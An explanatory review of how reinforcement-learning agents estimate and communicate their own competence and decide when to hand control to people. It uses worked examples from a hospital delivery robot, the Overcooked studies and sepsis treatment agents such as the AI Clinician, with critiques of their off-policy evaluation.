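In ten demonstrations, a cardboard box blocked the robot's route. The robot stopped, the surprise test triggered a new forecast, and the screen showed "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove the robot around the box and handed control back. A new forecast then gave "very good confidence", and the robot finished the route. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the sequence works technically but not that it would benefit ordinary operators.

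The timing is a bigger concern. In simulation, checking one observation for surprise took about 0.003 seconds, but a new forecast took 46 seconds on average because the software had to simulate the rest of the task several times. A warning is useful only if

time to detect + time to forecast + time for the person to respond < time until harm

A robot that travels at half a metre per second and is ten metres from the stairs will reach them in 20 seconds, but the forecast alone would take more than 40. In the demonstrations, the delay only made the task slower, because the robot could stand still while it calculated. Designers who use slow forecasts therefore need to make sure the agent can stop safely, as a hospital robot can but a car in fast traffic may not be able to.

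They could also send the nurse the result of the surprise test at once ("something is not as expected, slowing down") and the forecast when it is ready. A more sensitive trigger keeps the forecasts more up to date but uses more computing time. Conlon and colleagues suggest a sensitive setting for a rover on Mars and a less sensitive one for a robot delivering food in San Francisco, where needless pauses would annoy customers.

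### A running commentary

Besides reporting how well the work will go, an agent can announce what it is doing so that a partner can plan around it. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tests this with an agent called HA² in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players share a cramped kitchen and try to serve as many soups as possible.

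HA² has two learned layers. A manager chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a worker makes the individual moves. People can understand the manager's choices directly, so the software can turn them into messages without a second model to infer the agent's reasons.

The manager makes a new choice ten times a second. In a pilot with eight students, messages at every step overwhelmed people. The final system sent a message only when the person was in the agent's way, the subtask was essential to the soup, the agent had walked a long way since its last message, or the agent switched to a new subtask. It waited at least six seconds between messages.

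The main experiment had 38 participants, each of whom played four rounds of 80 seconds:

| | No messages | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per round, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

People who heard the messages improved fastest, but the differences in improvement across the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The audio group also seems to have started from a lower level. If the scores are averages over the four rounds and rose in a straight line with these slopes, the audio group would have scored about 99 points in the first round and the group without messages about 118, and both would have scored about 132 in the last. The voice may have distracted people at first, or the groups may have differed by chance.

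The only clear result was that the audio group had a weaker bond with the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha think a spoken plan sounds like a promise, which this agent cannot keep. In the six seconds between messages, the manager could change its decision about 60 times. One participant who read the messages noticed that the agent announced one thing and then did another. Others in the text group overlooked the messages until late in the experiment, which may be why the messages did not weaken their bond with the agent. The quality of the computer voice also varied between browsers, and an unpleasant voice alone could have lowered the ratings.

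One participant commented that they wanted to divide up the tasks, which requires knowing what the agent will do after its current step. Another wanted the agent to notice human mistakes and say "Get out the way" instead of describing its own goal. HA² can meet neither request, because it doesn't plan beyond the present moment and treats the other player's position as part of the kitchen. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* divides such exchanges into four stages: the robot assesses itself, it communicates the result, the person understands it, and the robot perceives the person's intentions and values. HA² cannot carry out the fourth stage.

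For the hospital robot, a useful message might be "I need the left side of this corridor for the next minute." The nurse can rely on this message only if the software then keeps the robot on that route, except when safety requires a change. Fernandes and Sardinha recommend giving the manager a longer commitment of this kind and a model of its human partner. However, a committed robot will sometimes keep to a route after a better one has opened up.

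### Novices and experts

Experienced colleagues may not need the agent's commentary. In a 2021 study by Rohan Paleja and colleagues, participants built things in the game Minecraft with help from an agent that fetched and made materials. According to Fernandes and Sardinha's summary, novices did better when the agent reported its current status but not when they saw its whole decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations, presumably because the explanations distracted them from work they were already doing well. Participants rated the explaining agents more highly whether or not their own performance improved.

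The kitchen experiment is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Its participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Those who received no messages scored about 11 points more than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Another option is to explain the agent between rounds, when nobody is busy. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, trained Overcooked agents whose policies were decision trees small enough to read. In a study with 50 people, teams that could edit the tree after each round improved over successive rounds and did better than teams that could only read it. But agents with ordinary, unreadable neural networks were easier to train and performed better, and a simple cooperative strategy written by hand beat every learned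 agent.

An example from the same paper shows why editing can matter more than explaining. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the efficient approach is to pass ingredients across the central counter. When a person tried this with a published agent trained by reinforcement learning, the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining time and the team scored zero. When the person switched to the agent's way, with each player fetching their own ingredients, the team scored 40. Announcing the agent's current subtask would not have fixed this, though a warning that it had never learned to work with handoffs might at least have saved the person from trying.

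### When is an interruption worth its cost?

A handover is the most expensive message, since the nurse has to stop what she is doing, understand the situation and act. Suppose a failed delivery costs the ward 40 minutes of staff time, and a request for help costs the nurse five minutes. If she guides the robot, the delivery still fails 2% of the time. With p as the robot's chance of failing on its own, the expected costs in minutes are:

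Act alone: 40p

Ask the nurse: 5 + 0.02 × 40 = 5.8

Acting alone and asking lose the same amount of time on average when p, the robot's chance of failure, is 14.5%. On a dry floor, where the robot fails 1% of the time, acting alone loses an average of 0.4 minutes, and asking would waste more than five. On a wet floor, where it fails half the time, acting alone loses an average of 20 minutes, so the robot should ask.

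The answer changes at night, when the nurse is alone with 20 patients and an interruption might be equivalent to losing 25 minutes. Asking is then equivalent to losing 25.8 minutes, and the robot should not ask even on a wet floor. If it can wait half an hour for the floor to dry, and the delay is equivalent to losing only ten minutes, waiting is better than asking or acting alone. If failure could mean a fall onto someone on the stairs, 40 minutes is far too low an estimate of the harm, and the hospital should not let the robot act alone.

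In their report *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write that besides acting and asking, an agent may need to wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, and that it has to allow for slow replies and actions already under way. They also warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that handing a problem to someone who lacks the context, time or expertise to solve it doesn't help.

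### Learning how much autonomy to take

The costs in such a calculation are easier to estimate than the probabilities, particularly for a robot that has just arrived on the ward. Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues proposed in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) that the agent should learn from how people respond to it. Their competence-aware system chooses an action together with one of several levels of autonomy, such as:

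| Level | What happens | What the person's response can teach the system |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | A person does the job | Nothing about the robot's own action |
| Verified autonomy | The robot proposes an action and waits | The person approves or refuses |
| Supervised autonomy | The robot acts while a person watches | The person overrides it or lets it continue |
| Unsupervised autonomy | The robot acts alone | Nothing, because nobody is watching |

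The system records these responses and uses them to estimate how a person would respond to each action in each situation. It then picks the combination of action and level with the lowest expected cost, which includes the person's time. Designers can restrict it to cautious levels at first and allow more autonomy as the record grows.

For example, suppose the robot asks for approval at each glass door, which takes the nurse one minute, and that any action she would refuse would lose 40 minutes. A simple cautious estimate of her refusal rate adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal to the record. After 20 approvals and no refusals, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%. Going through without asking would then lose 1.8 minutes on average, so the robot should keep asking. After 38 approvals, the estimate is 2.5% and the expected loss is exactly one minute, so from the next approval on,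 the robot saves time on average by not asking.

In this framework, the agent's competence in a situation is the level of autonomy that would be optimal if the system knew exactly how people would respond. Basich and colleagues proved that the system eventually settles on that level under certain conditions, including consistent responses from people, and tested the approach in simulated delivery and driving tasks. The robot learns where people need to be involved and doesn't have to get better at driving to reach that level.

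The method uses human approval as its measure of success, so it is only as reliable as the approvals. If a nurse taps "yes" without looking, the robot learns that it no longer needs to ask. Once it acts unsupervised, it also stops receiving feedback, so it could miss a change such as a new floor polish unless it monitors its results or occasionally asks again. A hospital can reduce the danger by setting fixed limits, such as no unsupervised travel near the stairs regardless of the robot's record. Mirsky and colleagues argue more generally that an agent may learn to earn more autonomy, but that this should not replace respect for the limits its user has chosen.

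Inconsistent feedback can also be useful. If the nurse approves the short path on some mornings and refuses it on others, and the robot cannot detect any difference between those mornings, its description of the situation is probably missing a relevant feature. Basich and colleagues later extended their system to look for features that explain such patterns. If the hospital robot had a moisture reading that its policy had ignored, the system could use the nurse's refusals to identify moisture as the condition that controls the robot's competence.

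### Would the person do better?

It seems natural for an agent to hand over whenever it is unsure. But a handover helps only if the person is more likely to succeed. Using the earlier costs, the robot should hand over when

(nurse's chance of success − robot's chance of success) × 40 > 5

The next table compares this rule with a robot that hands over whenever its own chance of success is below 80%:

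| Situation | Robot alone | Nurse in control | Robot's uncertainty alone | Comparison with the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry corridor | 99% | 99% | Keep going | Keep going |
| Wet corridor | 50% | 98% | Hand over | Hand over (saves 19 minutes for 5) |
| Glass door | 90% | 98% | Keep going | Keep going (would save 3 minutes for 5) |
| Dark storeroom, nurse steering by camera | 60% | 45% | Hand over | Keep going |

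In the storeroom the robot is unsure, but handing over would be a mistake because the nurse can see almost nothing and would do worse. At the glass door, the robot could make the opposite mistake of not asking for help when it should. If a failure there wasted 100 minutes, the nurse's advantage of eight percentage points would save eight minutes on average, while asking her would take five. A robot that considered only its own 90% chance of success would never ask.

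Learning to defer means training a model to decide when to hand a decision to a person. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel developed it for classifiers in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), where the model learns from examples that include the decisions of the person it will work with. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to train a classifier and its deferral rule together so that, with enough data, they approach the best possible combination. If interrupting the person has no downside, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the classifier. Training the two together also lets the model concentrate on cases that people find hard and leave people the cases they handle well.

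The main practical difficulty is getting data about the person. The hospital would need records of how nurses did in the same situations, including rare ones, and nurses differ. Records from planned work could also overstate how well a nurse does when called away from a patient with five seconds' notice. In their second round, Warmsley and colleagues replaced their threshold with a network that predicted with about 83% accuracy whether the participant would help, but such a network doesn't predict whether the help would be any good.

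An agent that makes a sequence of decisions also has to consider when to hand over, because the timing affects the chance of success. The nurse may have a 98% chance of success if she takes over before the robot enters the wet corridor, but a much lower chance if the robot is already sliding. The robot therefore has to compare handing over now with handing over later and with carrying on alone. The same problem arises when an agent advises on treatment over several days.

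### A budget for attention

An agent that isn't penalized for warnings can warn constantly and never miss a failure. In 2021, *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a competition series led by the French grid operator RTE, tried to prevent this by limiting how much of an imaginary operator's attention each agent could use. Antoine Marot and colleagues describe the design in *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust*.

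The agents ran a simulated electricity grid and had to keep power lines from overloading while demand changed and an opponent disconnected lines without warning. An agent could also send an alarm that named the part of the grid where it predicted trouble. Each alarm used up some of an attention budget, which recovered slowly. If the grid then collapsed, the agent's score depended on whether an alarm had named the right area and had come early enough for an operator to act, but not so early as to be meaningless. An agent that kept the grid running to the end did not need to have sent any alarms. The alarm score counted alongside the cost of running the grid, so teams could not win on warnings alone.

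This is a better test of warnings than accuracy alone, because it scores timing and location and discourages unnecessary alarms. An agent that uses up its alarms on minor overloads has none left when a serious one develops. But the operator was only a number in the scoring software, so the competition could not show whether a real operator would have understood an alarm or prevented the collapse. An alarm that would have prompted a good intervention scored no higher than one that would have caused confusion. The 2023 edition asked agents to flag the lines whose loss they could not handle. This is closer to a statement of competence, and the organisers could check it each time the opponent disconnected one of those lines.

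The hospital can use the same reasoning to choose how sensitive its robot's warnings should be. Suppose the robot would fail in 20 of 1,000 deliveries, and the nurse can rescue any delivery she is warned about. Each warning costs her five minutes and each rescue saves 40:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms | 49 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
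| Share of warnings that are real | 27% | 55% |
| Minutes saved by rescues | 720 | 480 |
| Minutes spent on warnings | 335 | 110 |
| Net saving in minutes | 385 | 370 |

The sensitive setting saves slightly more time in this calculation, but it interrupts the nurse three times as often, and nearly three in four of its warnings are false. The calculation also assumes that she answers every warning. If the false alarms led her to ignore even a tenth of all warnings, the net saving would fall to about 347 minutes, less than with the strict setting. When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, so designers need to test how people respond after weeks of warnings as well as how many failures the detector catches.

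Varying the form of the message can also reduce the burden. A robot with moderate confidence could change a light from green to amber for a nurse to check when she has time, and call her only when it needs her. Conlon and colleagues similarly suggest treating "fair" confidence as a signal to monitor the robot more closely without taking over. The robot could also ask its questions together at the start of the shift, when one conversation about wet floors might replace ten interruptions.

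### What happens to human skill?

Good handover rules reduce people's workload. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) studied simulated drones that defend an airport. People who corrected trained drones when necessary reported less mental demand, time pressure and effort than people who controlled all the drones themselves, and their teams performed better. The person decided when to step in, so the study shows the benefit of delegation but does not test an agent's requests for help.

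Over months, the lighter workload can erode people's skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work through which operators keep their skills, yet they must still step in when something unusual goes wrong. A robot that hands over only the hardest 2% of its deliveries will call on a nurse who has hardly steered it in weeks. Her chance of success may have fallen below the 98% in the robot's records, in which case a deferral rule based on those records will hand over too often.

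There is some evidence of such a decline in medicine, though the software involved detects growths in images and does not learn by reinforcement. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those they examined without the AI afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the drop.

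The obvious remedy is practice, so the robot could hand over some deliveries it could manage alone, preferably at quiet times and in conditions similar to those where it will need help. At five minutes each, two practice runs a week would take the nurse about nine hours a year, and the robot could use the results to update its estimate of her ability. A simulator could cover situations too dangerous to practise on the ward. Mirsky and colleagues recommend checking whether people's knowledge and skills persist without the agent's assistance, since good results during joint work can conceal a growing dependence. The nurse could, for example, complete a few deliveries on her own every few months, including one on a wet floor.

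## How can a treatment-advising agent show clinicians where it is reliable?

An agent that recommends drug doses has to learn from records of what doctors did, and its designers have to judge its competence from the same kind of records. They can't let it practise and count its failures, as a hospital can with a delivery robot in an empty corridor at night, because a failure could kill a patient.

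Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, reports hospital mortality of over 40% from septic shock, the most severe form. Doctors usually give intravenous fluids first, then add vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, if the fluids aren't enough. Experts still disagree about how to balance the two, so an agent might find something doctors have missed, but there is no accepted answer to compare its advice with.

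### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The best-known agent of this kind is the AI Clinician, introduced by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. For each patient they took up to 72 hours of data on 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and divided the data into four-hour steps. They then built a Markov decision process:

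- **States:** A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar conditions. Two further states stand for discharge and death.
- **Actions:** Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 combinations. The lowest level of each is none, and the other four divide the doses that doctors gave into quarters.
- **Reward:** The agent receives 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor is 0.99 per step.
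- **Transitions:** The researchers counted how often each combination led from one state to another and left out transitions seen fewer than five times.

An algorithm called policy iteration then found the combination with the highest value in each state. The result is a table with one recommendation per state, not a deep network. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) had used deep reinforcement learning the year before. Other deep versions followed, including *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*. A network can distinguish between patients whom the table puts in the same group, but its designers have the same difficulty checking its advice.

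On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have received them 30% of the time if doctors had followed its advice.

### Estimating results from old decisions

Komorowski and colleagues could not give patients the recommended doses and see who survived. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one policy from decisions made under another. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient a weight by multiplying one ratio for every decision:

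Weight = product of (AI's probability of the dose given / doctors' probability of the dose given)

The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards. Since the AI Clinician always picks the same dose in a given state, a single mismatch with the doctor's choice would reduce a patient's weight to zero. To avoid this, the researchers treated the policy as choosing the recommended dose 99% of the time and one of the other 24 combinations the remaining 1%. If doctors chose the recommended dose in 10% of cases, a match multiplies the weight by 9.9. If the patient instead received a different dose that doctors chose half the time, the mismatch multiplies the weight by about 0.0008.

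A record therefore counts for much only if the doctors happened to do what the AI Clinician would have recommended nearly all the way through. In the test hospitals, patients received close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time and close to the recommended vasopressor dose about 58% of the time. If the two were independent, both would match in about 21% of decisions. The number of patients who match at every decision would then shrink quickly:

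| Time | Decisions | Patients whose doses all match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 | About 16,500 |
| 8 hours | 2 | About 3,400 |
| 12 hours | 3 | About 720 |
| 24 hours | 6 | About 7 |

Even if all seven of these patients survived, the true survival rate under the policy could plausibly be as low as 59%. In reality, matches are not independent, so more than seven patients would match. But many of the extra patients would be stable ones to whom both the doctors and the AI Clinician kept giving little or no treatment, and they would probably have survived anyway.

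Designers can make the problem visible by reporting the effective sample size, where w is each patient's weight:

Effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the 100 records contain about as much information as four equally weighted ones.

The AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5 in the test hospitals, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. This difference looks suspicious when roughly converted into deaths. In those hospitals, 16.4% of the patients died, so the doctors' average reward without discounting would be 67.2 (0.836 × 100 − 0.164 × 100). Their estimated value is about 85% of that, which fits a reward discounted over 16 or 17 steps. With the same discount, the AI Clinician's value could be at most about 85, so a value of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died. More plausibly, a few survivors with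 large weights dominate the estimate.

### Criticisms and replies

As a precaution, the researchers built 500 versions of the agent and selected the one whose value had the highest lower confidence limit, so a high average alone was not enough. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. But doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so patients who received far more than the recommended dose may have died more often because they were sicker. In a 2018 paper on evaluating such agents, Omer Gottesman and colleagues showed that this kind of comparison can make even random doses or no treatment look like good policies.

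Other critics have questioned the recommendations themselves. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* examines the treatments the agent would give individual patients, which averages can hide. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) write in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that the recommendations often differ from doctors' best understanding, possibly because of biases in how the evaluation weights patients' outcomes.

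The developers responded with a working paper, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, which explains their work in more detail for other researchers. Their original paper had said that the system needed clinical trials. Reanalyzing the same patient records can't fully settle the dispute, because the records don't show what would have happened to a patient on a different dose.

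The records also leave out things the doctors knew. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 clinicians to treat patients from recorded data, and 11 said they would next want to examine the patient. They might, for example, raise the patient's legs or use ultrasound to find out whether more fluid would help. Suppose doctors gave vasopressors early mainly to patients who had done badly on such a test. The records would show patients with the same blood pressure but different treatments, and the agent would wrongly attribute the effect of a difference between the patients to the drug. More records of the same kind would not correct this error.

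### Several options and the evidence for each

A single recommendation can make an agent seem more certain than it is. When Sivaraman and colleagues displayed all the AI Clinician's estimates for a patient, they noticed that it often gave several treatments similar values. One remedy is to show every treatment whose value is close to the best:

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × highest Q in that state

Here ζ is the loss the designers will accept, and the values must not be negative. If four treatments have values of 80, 78, 77 and 60 and ζ is 5%, the clinician sees the first three. The clinician can choose among them using information the agent lacks, such as an ultrasound result or the patient's wishes. In 2020, Shengpu Tang and colleagues proposed an agent that learns such sets.

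Small losses can add up over a long treatment. If a clinician gave up 5% of the value at each of 18 decisions, only about 40% would remain in the worst case. Designers should therefore calculate each value on the assumption that the clinician may later choose any of the options shown, not always the best one.

Two treatments can also have similar estimated values even though one estimate is based on far more patients. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. If 20 of 25 possible treatment combinations include a vasopressor, those 20 would share only about 15% of the recorded decisions. For a state that occurs 200 times in the records, each of the 20 would have an average of 1.5 examples.

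The following invented figures show what this does to a ranking:

| Treatment | Survivors among similar patients | Observed survival | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid only | 738 of 900 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Fluid and a low vasopressor dose | 116 of 140 | 83% | 76–89% |
| High vasopressor dose only | 6 of 6 | 100% | 54–100% |

An agent that ranked treatments by observed survival would recommend the third, which has the least data. The AI Clinician's minimum of five examples is too low to prevent this. An agent could instead rank treatments by the lower end of each treatment's range, or mark the third as having too little data to rank.

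Sivaraman and colleagues built a display that lists five treatments by estimated value and colours each one according to how often doctors chose it for similar patients. The colours show clinicians how much data lies behind each estimate, but they also show which treatments are popular. One participant gave up a plan to restart vasopressors partly because few doctors had done so. Others worried that the colours would steer beginners towards common mistakes. A count of similar patients ("6 in the records") would be harder to misread as advice.

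Clinicians could also look at the records behind an estimate. In 2020 Gottesman and colleagues proposed highlighting the recorded decisions that affect the estimate most, so that experts can check whether they are typical cases or errors in the data.

### States that no treatment seems to improve

Sometimes none of the agent's options is good. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, trained software to look for "dead-ends", which are states from which a patient will die whatever doctors do next. One deep network learned from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. If Q_D is the value it learns, then in theory

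Lowest achievable chance of death = −Q_D(s, a)

A Q_D value of −0.8 means that the patient would have an 80% chance of dying after this treatment even if every later decision were the best possible. A policy should therefore choose the treatment with a probability of at most 1 + Q_D, which is 20% here. A second network, with a reward of 1 for recovery, provides a check. Finding treatments to avoid requires less information from the data than finding the best one, because the records may show that a treatment went badly without showing what would have gone well.

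The study used records of 19,611 sepsis patients and the same 25 dose combinations as the AI Clinician. For testing, it set aside the records of 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. A true dead-end has a value of −1, but networks trained on limited data are not accurate enough for that value to serve as the threshold. The software therefore red-flags a state when the first network's median value across treatments falls to −0.25 or the second's falls to 0.75. A yellow flag with looser thresholds gives earlier warning but more false alarms.

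A patient can therefore survive after a red flag. Flags lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of the survivors. That is about 92 and 13 people in the test data, so roughly one in eight patients with a flag that long survived. Fatemi and colleagues warn that nobody should use the flags alone to deny a patient treatment. Their proper use is to bring a doctor to the bedside sooner. In patients who received a flag, the estimated values had started to fall four to eight hours before it.

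The flags could also reflect doctors' pessimism. The researchers count a patient as having died at the last record, which may be the point where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. If doctors usually stop treatment in a certain condition, nearly all patients in that condition die, and the network may learn to treat the condition as a dead-end even if some patients could have recovered. Komorowski and colleagues had excluded patients if doctors appeared to have withdrawn their treatment. Fatemi and colleagues did not test their method on another hospital's data or have clinicians review the treatments it advised against.

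### When the agent should give no recommendation

In intensive care, a clinician makes the final decision, so an advisory agent hands over by withholding its recommendation. It could withhold one when its data include too few similar patients to support any option, or when its estimates for all the options overlap. The screen should show the reason, such as "no recommendation: 4 similar patients", because a clinician could mistake a blank space for advice to change nothing.

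The timing of a deferral to a clinician matters because doctors cannot easily remove a litre of fluid once they have given it. Shalmali Joshi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez developed a form of learning to defer for sequences of medical decisions, which compares the likely results of deferring now and deferring later. Suppose the agent is confident about the next dose but has almost no records of what happens after it. A method that considers one decision at a time would recommend the dose, while theirs could defer before the dose is given. They tested it in simulators, where researchers can try both choices, but in a hospital the comparison would depend on old records.

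### What clinicians do with the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues gave each of their 24 clinicians four real cases on a screen. The researchers had rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records from 18,143 patients and picked moments when its recommendations differed from common practice. The clinicians decided the first case alone. For the second they saw a plain recommendation, for the third they also saw which measurements had determined the patient's state, and for the fourth they saw five ranked treatments.

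They chose the same treatment as the AI Clinician in 42% of decisions with its advice and 33% without it, with little difference between the displays. What they said while deciding showed four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | The advice never affected a decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They weighed parts of the advice, such as one drug, the dose or the timing |
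| Consider | 3 | They followed the advice completely or not at all, depending on how sure they were |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of the advice every time |

The advice was available for 72 decisions. It had no effect on 45 of them, and clinicians changed their decision to match it completely in only 12. About 30 decisions matched the advice, so most of the agreement was probably coincidence, and a hospital that measured reliance by counting matches would overestimate the agent's influence.

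When clinicians negotiate with an agent by accepting only part of its advice, the competence it reports may not apply to the treatment they choose. The negotiators accepted the advice on one drug but not the other in 14 of their 36 decisions. The AI Clinician's estimate applies to a combination of doses, so a doctor who gives the fluid but leaves out the vasopressor has chosen a different action, with a different estimate and perhaps far fewer similar patients. A better display would update the estimate and the number of similar patients as soon as the doctor edits the plan. The estimate also assumes that doctors will follow the policy for the rest of the stay, which almost none of these clinicians would have done.

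Some objections were about limits that the designers could have stated at the start. One dose level was 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which a participant compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Several participants would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours, because they normally check its effect after one or two hours. Eight expected the agent to follow the standard guidelines and became sceptical when it didn't.

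Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured influence more directly. They had 86 intensive-care doctors enter exact doses for 16 cases each. Every doctor worked under four conditions, on different patients: no extra information, other doctors' doses, the AI Clinician's recommendation, and the recommendation with an explanation of which measurements mattered most. The average differences from the doses chosen without extra information were:

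| Information shown | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The explanation did not increase the effect of the recommendation. Doctors rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher did not follow the advice more closely. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, however, clinicians found the AI more useful when it gave explanations, and the measurement chart raised their ratings by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. Growing familiarity may have contributed to this increase, because every clinician saw the displays in the same order.

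Neither result is evidence against telling doctors where an agent is reliable, because a list of important measurements doesn't show how many patients the advice is based on or how often it is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations had no confidence range. A larger change in dose also doesn't mean better treatment, since nobody knows the right dose for these patients. A more useful trial would include some recommendations with very little support and measure whether a warning makes doctors follow those less often while still following well-supported ones as often as before.

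In a 2025 study by Paul Festor and colleagues, 38 doctors in a simulated intensive-care room received AI recommendations, some of them unsafe. Most rejected the unsafe advice, and many sought help from a senior colleague. Doctors can evidently catch blatant errors without a warning, so telling them how much data supports a recommendation would be most useful when the advice looks reasonable but rests on almost no data.

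### Vasopressin and the evidence since 2025

The most prominent recent study asks a narrower question. Doctors treating septic shock usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin, but trials give little guidance on when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in the journal JAMA, trained an agent on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then evaluated it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals:

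| | Doctors | Agent's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is better evidence than there is for the AI Clinician, because the study compared only two actions and the researchers adjusted for many differences between patients.

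But there was again little direct support for the exact rule. Among the 2,362 patients for whom it recommended vasopressin and whose doctors gave it at some point, only 338 (14%) started in the recommended hour. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave every part of the reward equal weight or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. None of these choices is obviously wrong, so the benefit depends partly on decisions that a doctor reading the recommendation would not see. An unmeasured variable could also explain the result if it were associated with both agreement and mortality by a factor of about 1.46. A doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks might well be associated that strongly with both.

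Outside specialists have been cautious. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in mortality. The Society of Critical Care Medicine, in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that the severity of shock matters more than any time limit.

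Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before doctors use the rule. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, they plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues mentioned an ongoing prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician. There appear to be no published results from a randomised trial of either system with patients.

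In a 2023 trial by Guangyu Wang and colleagues, a reinforcement learning agent recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The patients' average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/l, but the trial was small and had no control group. Doctors can measure glucose several times a day and quickly notice if the agent's advice is poor, whereas survival from sepsis gives only one result per patient, at the end.

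Sepsis agents could gain this advantage by also predicting something that staff can check within hours, such as whether blood pressure will rise after a dose of fluid. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes separate models that estimate patients' response to fluid. A hospital could record such predictions for some months without showing them to clinicians, so that treatment would not change, and compare them with what happened. This would test how well the agent predicts patients' responses, but not whether its recommendations save lives.

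### What medical device rules require

In the United States, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration interpreted this narrowly in its 2022 guidance. It treated software for urgent decisions as a device, and it favoured lists of options, which near-equivalent sets would provide, over a single instruction. It also asked developers to show doctors what the software doesn't know about a patient, such as missing or unexpected data. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its position on single recommendations where only one option is clinically appropriate. For AI that counts as a device, draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that the labelling describe the model's performance and known limitations.

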